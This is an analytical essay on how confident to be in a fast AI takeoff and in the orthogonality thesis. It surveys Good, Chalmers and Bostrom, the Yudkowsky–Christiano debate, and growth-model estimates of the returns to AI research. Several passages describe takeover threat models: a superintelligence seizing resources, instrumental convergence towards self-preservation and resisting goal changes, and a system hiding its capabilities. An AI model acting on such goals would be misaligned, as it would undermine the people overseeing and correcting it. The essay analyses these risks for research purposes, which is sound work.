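# How confident to be in a fast AI takeoff and in the orthogonality thesis

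## The two claims, their versions, and what a credence in them is

In a fast takeoff, artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level research ability to ability far beyond it within months or a few years. The usual reason for expecting one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Writers who think advanced AI could be catastrophic often rely on both claims. Estimates of how probable the claims are vary widely, partly because people use the same two names for quite different claims.

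### Good's explosion and Bostrom's axes

The first claim goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His better-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention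 that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this proviso, but the novelist Vernor Vinge kept it, as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* shows.

Good did not say how long the explosion would take. He also moved too quickly from "could design a better machine" to "explosion", because the gains could shrink with each generation. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, every machine would design a better one, but their abilities would still level off. Whether the gains shrink or grow is a question for growth models.

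In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave Good's reasoning explicit premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++ soon after. Each is meant to hold "absent defeaters", meaning wars, bans, lack of interest or anything else that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others. He let "soon after" mean "within decades". He thought "within years" would not be unreasonable, but his argument does not depend on it.

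The second claim has its standard statement in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and final goals as two perpendicular axes on a graph, with each point on the graph a possible agent. His examples of agents far from human concerns include one that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that wants as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence he meant something like instrumental rationality, that is, skill at choosing means to given ends, whatever the ends are. The definition matters because it keeps certain objections out. Bostrom borrowed a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Perhaps this man is irrational. He could still be superb at prediction and planning, and Bostrom needed only that.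 (Whether moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, makes trouble for the thesis is a separate matter.)

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, uses the two claims together. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the book's central argument is that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that the extinction of human civilisation is a plausible default outcome of one. A system that had been through an intelligence explosion could take control of any resources on Earth, including people. If the explosion were quick, people would also have little time to notice a mistake and correct it. Orthogonality implies that a system could be that intelligent without being benevolent. Bostrom connects the two claims with a further premise, which he named instrumental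 convergence. It holds that agents with almost any final goal have reason to preserve themselves and to keep their goals from being changed, so a system could come into conflict with people without being hostile to them.

### Credence, prior and calibration

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A prior is the credence someone has before considering a given piece of evidence. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B assuming that A is true, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A).

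Suppose that Maria has a credence of 0.2 that better software alone will make AI progress accelerate and go on accelerating. A laboratory then announces that its research sped up sharply after it handed its experiments to AI systems. Maria judges that such an announcement had a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Her new credence should be

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43.

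The announcement has doubled her credence, but she still considers the claim less likely than not. If she had started at exactly 0, the top line would have been 0 and no announcement could have raised her credence. Good did much to develop this style of reasoning. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new evidence.

Maria is well calibrated if about a fifth of the claims to which she gives 0.2 turn out true, about half of those to which she gives 0.5, and so on. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. The miss counts against him a little, but even a perfectly calibrated person who gives 0.6 to each of ten claims should expect four of them to be false. Calibration is even harder to judge for takeoff, because there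 is no series of past takeoffs to check forecasts against. We can only look at the person's record on other questions and the reasons for the number.

Most credences in a takeoff are also conditional, though people often leave the condition unstated. Chalmers reported a credence of "somewhere over one-half" in human-level AI before 2100, which covers only his first premise. To get a credence in superintelligence by his route, we would have to multiply that number by the probability of AI+ given AI and then by the probability of AI++ given AI+. Someone who says "30% on fast takeoff" may mean 30% outright or 30% if human-level AI arrives at all, and the two differ greatly if the person doubts that it will arrive.

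### From faster research to a vertical line

The weakest version of the takeoff claim is that AI speeds up AI research, which is now hard to deny. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, but this version requires only some speed-up. Anthropic reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for the more demanding case of a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable.

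A stronger version is that progress runs several times faster for a while. The total amount of progress depends heavily on how long the speedup lasts. At five times the old pace, six months yields two and a half years' worth of progress, and five years yields twenty-five years' worth.

A still stronger claim is that years of progress will fit into months through software alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that once AI systems can fully automate AI research, software progress alone could plausibly enable faster and faster advances, even if hardware stayed constant. This self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware is called a software-driven intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design or chip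 manufacturing. The software loop is the classic one, and it gets most of the attention in arguments about speed because a new algorithm can be used at once, while a chip factory takes years to build.

The next version is that AI far beyond humans arrives within two years of human-level AI, which specifies an endpoint rather than a pace. Both ends of this interval are vague. If it starts with Chalmers's "AI", which matches the average human, much of it may pass before any system can do research. If it starts when AI matches the best researchers, the same history gives a much shorter takeoff. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, has argued for an abrupt takeoff since the 2000s. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his early estimates as anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point.

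At the far end are two claims that people tend to run together. One is about the shape of the curve, which heads towards a vertical line: each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Chalmers gave an example. Let a machine need two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and let this go on without limit. The first successor takes two years by the calendar, the next takes one, the next six months, and

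2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4,

so within four years there have been infinitely many generations. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers said, though he saw no reason to think that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits. The other claim is about duration, that the whole thing is over in days. Curves of the first kind need not be quick. If the first successor in the example took twenty years, with everything else in proportion, the vertical line would be forty years off.

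According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom's book calls a takeoff "fast" only if it takes minutes to days. A moderate takeoff takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. By these definitions, going from human level to superintelligence in eighteen months would be a moderate takeoff, though most people would call it fast.

### The dispute over "slow" and "fast"

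In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI would transform the world gradually, as industry did, or all at once. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradual side. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster world growth than any in modern history.

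Christiano mainly argues that whoever can build an impressive machine could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that the slightly worse one would already be very valuable. Yudkowsky answers that the effects people care about can come suddenly, even if someone later finds a measure that rose smoothly. He gives the example of a bomb, which either sustains a chain reaction or doesn't. He also points out that chimpanzee brains are much like human ones, yet chimpanzees haven't got even part of the way to building a spaceship. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so an easy improvement in those abilities could go unused for a long time, whereas companies constantly look for such improvements and will use each one as they find it. That seems a good reply to the analogy, but it leaves open whether AI research has similar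 thresholds.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this sort of exchange, in which one side cites the Industrial Revolution and the other cites the atomic bomb, "reference class tennis". In the terms of the previous section, the two sides are arguing about priors. History mostly supports Christiano on the measure he chose. AI Impacts looked for occasions when gross world product doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The figures are rough because nobody was measuring output at the time, but even two exceptions in twelve thousand years count against the pattern.

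Yudkowsky also objects to using economic output to measure takeoff. Regulators may keep useful systems out of the economy for years, as they have with self-driving cars, and a system with its own aims may hide what it can do. AI could then pass smoothly through every intermediate level of ability while output barely changed, and Christiano's test would classify the takeoff as fast.

The word "slow" is also confusing because it suggests that large effects are a long way off. In Christiano's picture they come early, with AI systems short of human level already adding to output and speeding up research, whereas in the abrupt picture little happens until a key insight arrives. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* notes that if the two takeoffs are drawn as curves that reach the top on the same date, the "slow" curve is higher at every point before then. Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for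 "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, adds that a gradual takeoff may well finish sooner, because AI starts contributing to AI development earlier. He would prefer the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". The comparison of curves assumes a shared end date, though, and someone who expects the key insight next year will expect the sharp takeoff to finish first.

A takeoff can also be slow in Christiano's sense and fast in the sense of months or a few years. For example, systems somewhat below human level could double world output over four years, and one of their successors could then go from human-level research to far beyond it in six months. Christiano, the best-known advocate of the "slow" view, puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, but the remaining two-thirds includes takeoffs like this one.

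### Three theses under one name

Orthogonality also has weak and strong versions, and they differ more than those of the takeoff claim. Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, and he allowed exceptions even to that. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold very complex motivations, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He added in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. His book is also about what is possible. The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) reads him as supposing that a superintelligent AI "could be" programmed with final goals that are stable and overwhelming, and says this wording is significant.

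Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form, which is close to Bostrom's, is that some possible agent pursues a given goal. The strong form is that such an agent "doesn't need to be twisted or complicated or inefficient", because pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. To explain this, he imagines aliens offering people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. Working out how to make a great many paperclips would be an ordinary problem, and people would approach it sensibly, stopping to eat and investing in better factories. Under the strong form, an agent that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at this as people who want the money. The thesis does not cover goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

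The strong form could therefore turn out to be false. It would be false if an agent could stay devoted to paperclips only by being unable to reflect on how pointless they are, and if that inability made it worse at science or planning than an agent with better goals. Yudkowsky explicitly accepts this risk and says he means the thesis to be true in practice, not by definition.

The remaining version is that the goals of the AI systems people actually build are unrelated to their capability. The word "orthogonal" invites this reading because statisticians use it for uncorrelated variables. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom defends it. Yudkowsky writes that orthogonality has no bearing on whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser or a nice AI. Bostrom even suggests a pattern among the goals of artificial minds, since he expects it to be easier to create an AI with a simple goal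 like counting sand than one with human-like values. Developers choose what to train for, and what they manage to instil may depend on how capable the system is. Those are empirical questions, and we can learn little about them from facts about which minds are possible.

The possibility of a hostile or indifferent superintelligence is a good answer to someone who thinks that intelligence guarantees kindness. But the classic risk argument, that catastrophe is a plausible default, also needs a claim about which goals are likely.

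### Which versions imply which

If one claim implies another, the first can't be more probable than the second, because the second is true whenever the first is and may be true in other cases too. For example, "AI far beyond humans arrives within days of human-level AI" implies "AI far beyond humans arrives within two years of human-level AI", so anyone who gives the first a credence of 0.3 must give the second at least 0.3.

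The takeoff claims cannot quite be ranked so that each one implies all those below it.

| If this is true | then so is this | but this may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes progress run several times faster for a while | AI speeds up AI research | Years of progress fit into months |
| AI fits years of progress into months through software alone | AI makes progress run several times faster for a while | AI far beyond humans arrives within two years of human level |
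| AI far beyond humans arrives within days of human level | It arrives within two years | Growth heads towards a vertical line |
| An arbitrary goal adds no difficulty to building a mind | Minds with such goals are possible | The goals of systems actually built are unrelated to their capability |

The two-year claim fits awkwardly with the others because fast software progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Software improvements could compress five years of progress into six months and then run out well before AI is far beyond human level. Or the distance from human level to far beyond it might be small enough to cross in two years at an ordinary pace, or with many new chips. Evidence about the pace of software research therefore bears on the two-year claim only when combined with a view about that distance.

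The claim that built systems' goals are unrelated to their capability would be true even if every AI, weak or strong, had exactly the goals its developers intended. Learning how capable a system was would then reveal nothing new about its goals. People are alarmed by a different claim, that the goals of capable systems will be scattered widely over the possible goals, most of which have no place for human beings.

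The rule also sets only upper limits. A credence of 0.95 that minds with arbitrary goals are possible is compatible with any credence from 0 to 0.95 in Yudkowsky's strong form, and it implies almost nothing about the systems that companies will train. "70% on orthogonality" could come from a philosopher with some doubts about what minds are possible or from an engineer who expects the next decade's models to want the wrong things. The number means very little unless the speaker names the version, and the same is true of "70% on fast takeoff".

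## When AI doing AI research would make progress accelerate

Better AI software works like a larger research staff, because the same computers can run more AI researchers, or better ones. But each improvement uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain are usually harder to find. Once AI does all the AI research, progress accelerates if the staff grows fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. Economists had modeled these two effects long before anyone applied the model to AI, and most quantitative work on a software-driven intelligence explosion starts from that model.

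### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

A is the quality of AI software. If A doubles, the same computers do twice as much work. R is research effort, which you can think of as the number of researchers. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast software improves, and δ is a constant that represents how productive each researcher is.

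The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so economists usually assume λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software:

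(dA/dt) / A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β).

With β = 1 and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate halves each time software doubles. With β = 0, the growth rate stays the same because ideas don't get harder to find.

As long as people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. Under full automation, R is the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run, so it grows in proportion to A. Writing R = kA, with k a constant, and putting this into the equation gives

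(dA/dt) / A = δ · (kA)^λ · A^(−β) = c · A^(λ−β),

where c stands for δk^λ. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. Researchers usually state the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort: the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The threshold is 1 because doubling the software also doubles a laboratory's automated staff. To keep improving the software at the same percentage rate after that doubling, the laboratory needs 2^(1/r) times as many researchers, which is exactly double when r = 1. If r = 2, it needs 1.4 times as many and has researchers to spare, but if r = 0.5, it needs four times as many and falls behind.

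### Two examples

Take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so that r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next ones take 4.6 months, 3.5 months and 2.7 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to

6 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 25 months.

The idealised curve therefore reaches a vertical line after about two years.

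If λ = 0.8 and β = 1, then r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling again takes six months, the next three take 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months, and the sixth takes a year. Software never stops improving, but the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take two years in the first case and ten years in the second, compared with five years if each doubling took six months.

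The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace depends on the difference between λ and β, which is much harder to estimate than their ratio. Halving both exponents in the first example, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r unchanged, but each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the vertical line moves from 25 months to about 47.

The values 1.40 and 1.01 are averages across three fields (computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models), not estimates for any particular kind of software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated them from the central estimates in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) then used the averages purely as an illustration in a mathematical study, *The Singularity Has a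 Distribution*.

A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic when they discuss earlier estimates. They explain that there is too little data to estimate the two exponents separately, but they hope the ratio is more reliable.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

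In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. The research institute Epoch AI repeated the analysis and got 0.25, as it reports in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* At 0.25, doubling productivity takes sixteen times the research effort. If AI software were like the rest of the economy, progress would slow sharply under full automation on fixed hardware.

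AI research has used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two that can't be repeated: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. But software seems to give a much better return on effort than most fields do, and the dispute is about whether that return is high enough for progress to accelerate.

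The usual way to estimate r follows from the equation. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, R^λ · A^(−β) must stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. This makes r the growth rate of software divided by that of effort. If software doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

The best data come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, measure how much each accepted change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time needed to match them. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly but not clearly below the threshold of 1. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving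 software, the central estimates were all above 1. But each of those estimates rests on a single average growth rate for software, and Epoch AI gives the chess figure more weight.

In a Forethought report on whether automated AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the speed of software progress in several fields with the growth of research inputs. Their range for r is 1 to 4. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central value of 1.2, from computer vision. They acknowledge that both papers draw heavily on estimates by Epoch AI's researchers, so the three works are far from independent.

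Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models, measuring effort by the number of papers published in a field each year. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% interval lies entirely above 1 only for language models.

| Field | Source | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Epoch AI | 0.25 | – |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
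| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The language-model figure is the most relevant but also one of the least secure. Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort, partly because ideas cross between fields. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, and a count of language papers omits that work. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort at OpenAI directly. Each year between 2022 and 2025, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency rose roughly threefold. Giving computing two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of the research budget, yields an r of about 0.96. Academic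 research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r.

The historical record also comes from a period when computing power was growing very fast. Some apparent software improvements may have worked only because computers were getting bigger, in which case r would be lower on fixed hardware. A simple adjustment for the computing power that experiments need would bring all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r below 1. But r could also be higher than most estimates suggest, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which have been large.

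Another mismatch between the measurements and the equation is that most estimates for AI use the efficiency of training. R grows exactly in proportion to A only if A is the efficiency of running AI systems, because then the same computers can run more of them. To get from more efficient training to a larger research staff, we have to assume that a laboratory uses the computing power it saves to train more capable systems, and that the greater capability is equivalent to having proportionally more researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable.

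I. J. Good's argument that better machines would lead to an explosion thus depends on a number that could easily be above or below 1. The estimates for AI itself lean towards above 1, but they leave a lot of probability below it, even before we consider anything the equation omits.

### A tenfold faster pace

Chan and colleagues use their averages to work out how fast progress might become. They start from today's pace, at which better software alone doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Since each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, a tenfold faster pace takes about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the times:

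4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

So within about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as now. This calculation applies only after AI has taken over all of the research, and it assumes that r stays constant and no other bottleneck appears. The authors note that r must eventually fall below 1 because software will reach physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. The 8.5 doublings would make software about 370 times as efficient on the same hardware, so the speedup requires that the limits allow at least that much improvement.

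For most of the 17 months, progress is slower than "tenfold" suggests. The 8.5 doublings would take a little over three years at today's pace, so the average speed over the period is only about twice today's. Most of the progress that compresses years into months would come after that period, where the equation is least trustworthy. With these numbers, its curve becomes vertical after 19 months, two months after the tenfold mark.

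The date is also sensitive to λ. If we lower λ to 1, the highest value economists normally allow, and keep r at 1.39, the tenfold mark moves from 17 months to about 23. With λ = 0.5, it moves to about 44 months. Someone could therefore accept Chan and colleagues' r and still doubt their timetable.

This calculation could underestimate how fast progress would be, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the enormous workforce that full automation would add all at once. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce from the amount of text that AI systems can generate. OpenAI's computers can produce about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a research task that allows a person up to eight hours. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies now employ thousands.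 Even if most of those millions got in one another's way, the first doubling after full automation might well take less than 4.5 months.

Li and colleagues studied a version of the equation in which improvements come at random times, and more often as software gets better. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the single date becomes a spread of possible dates. Forecasting doesn't get easier as the vertical line approaches, because the uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same proportion of the time left, even for someone who knows every parameter.

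### Capability and efficiency

An AI system can improve by becoming cheaper to run or by gaining new abilities. The growth equation combines both in a single quantity, A, and so implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli built a model that separates the two kinds of improvement.

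In his model, AI research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of them that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of good code doesn't make up for a shortage of good experimental designs.

Suppose that efficiency rises without limit while capability stands still. The tasks that only people can do then hold everything up. If L is the research output of the human staff working alone and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, total output can never exceed

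L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ (sigma) measures how easily work on one task substitutes for work on another. At Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, AI that can do half of the tasks raises output at most about sixfold, however many copies are running. AI that can do 90% of them could raise it about 370-fold.

If capability rises and efficiency doesn't, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but the computers can run only a fixed number of AI workers, which must be divided among those tasks. Total output can't exceed what these AI workers and the human workers produce together, and growth slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

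An explosion therefore requires both the efficiency return and the capability return to be above 1. Both are closely related to r. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency return is how many times efficiency doubles, and the capability return is how many times the ceiling in the formula above doubles.

Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. As continuously compounded rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07.

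To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The length of task that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to software. He estimated from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These figures give a capability return of 3.45.

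Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times and found wide 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1, which happened in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency return fell short in another 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

Most of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs comes from how fast AI is becoming more efficient to run. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

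The four estimates behind the rate also differ widely. The one closest to the quantity used in the model is based on falling prices for AI systems that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and gives 3.2-fold a year. Two others, based on training, give about 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold. The fourth is only about 9% a year, because it excludes every improvement whose benefit depends on the size of the computers. The efficiency return is about 1.4 at 3.2-fold and about 0.1 at 9%. The 9% figure is probably too low here, because a company whose stock of computers had stopped growing would still have today's very large ones, on which the excluded improvements work well.

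Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of a software-driven intelligence explosion, and it shouldn't be used as a credence in one. The percentage depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The model also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they would need to train new systems and do experiments. If computing power for either ran short, progress could stall even in a draw where both returns were above 1. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of that would have to cut the 49% to about 29%.

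Other omissions could push the 49% up. AI never automates research completely in this model, although some forecasters expect it to come close within a few years. The model would also treat a system that chose research directions better than any human only as a more efficient worker on that one task. I would be wary of correcting the estimate in only one direction.

An explosion in Tadepalli's sense can also be very gradual, since it requires only that the growth rate keep rising as the technology improves. If λ = 1.07 and β = 1 in the simple growth equation, and the first doubling takes nine months, as at his baseline rate, progress takes about fourteen years to become ten times as fast, and software would have to improve more than a hundred-trillion-fold on the way. Some of the 49% consists of cases like this, which are too slow to count as a fast takeoff. The probability that r is above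 1 is therefore higher than the probability that software improvements alone compress years of progress into months.

### Generation time

In the growth equation, enough researchers can make any amount of progress in five minutes, and each improvement immediately starts contributing to the next. In reality, people or AI systems have to design, train, test and deploy each new system. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that the generation time determines whether growth can be singular, meaning that it rises toward infinity as it approaches a definite date.

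If every generation takes three months, there can be only finitely many generations by any given date. Each makes a finite improvement, so software is still at a finite level, however large the improvements are. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never goes below some minimum, such as a day.

Growth is singular if it becomes infinite in a finite time, which requires infinitely many generations to fit into that time. They do in David Chalmers's example, where the generation time halves at every step. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements add up to an infinite total. The improvements can get smaller, as long as they shrink slowly enough that their total is still infinite.

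Software can still grow faster than any exponential without meeting this condition. If its quality starts at 10 and each three-month generation squares it, quality rises to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and reaches 10^16 after a year. The doubling time shrinks towards zero because each generation contains more doublings than the last, but each generation still takes three months, so the growth curve has no vertical asymptote. Ord argues that once we take generation time into account, we should expect a strong feedback loop to produce this kind of growth, with singular growth as the special case.

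Li and colleagues reached a matching result by adding a fixed delay between improving the software and using it for research. Any delay, however short, prevents software quality from becoming infinite in a finite time. If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential, because in the long run software quality is raised to roughly the power r after each delay.

Few people who use these equations believe that growth would actually reach infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a singular curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the prediction was wrong. Ord points out that a singular curve can still describe part of a process well, just as an exponential can describe the early spread of a disease that later runs out of people to infect.

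Generation time matters for the less extreme claims too. At the tenfold mark in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software doubles about every two weeks, while large training runs can now take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new run, each run would have to deliver about a hundredfold improvement to keep up that pace. Laboratories can avoid some of the waiting by improving a model after its main training or giving it better tools, and more efficient training could shorten the runs. It is unclear how much these measures can reduce the delay.

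Ord's argument should greatly lower anyone's credence in a literal vertical line, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that years of progress could fit into months. If four successive three-month generations each made software ten times better, it would be ten thousand times better after a year. The same improvement would take five years at one doubling every 4.5 months.

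## Reasons to think the acceleration would stall

Progress can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. The growth equation assumes that r is constant and that only the difficulty of finding new ideas slows research. Sceptics doubt both assumptions. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) presents the most thorough philosophical case for doubt.

### Thorstad's target

For the sake of argument, Thorstad grants more than many sceptics do, accepting that "general intelligence" is a meaningful notion and that machines may get close to the human level of it. He denies that the general intelligence of self-improving machines would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above the average person's. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce this. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even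 if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

Many people who expect a fast takeoff expect less than this. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to the sceptics by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought, argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. So for each of Thorstad's objections, it matters how much progress could happen before growth slowed.

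He first argues that sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that it has a low prior and needs strong evidence. That seems fair for accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude, which has hardly any precedent, but it is less persuasive against a speedup lasting a year or two. If a laboratory's research staff suddenly grew a thousandfold, it would be more surprising if research didn't speed up than if it did.

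### Harder ideas, slow steps and physical limits

Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as research continues, much as fish get harder to catch in a pond that nobody restocks, because the easy ones go first. Drug companies won approval for over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, took vastly more labour and money. Thorstad adds that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

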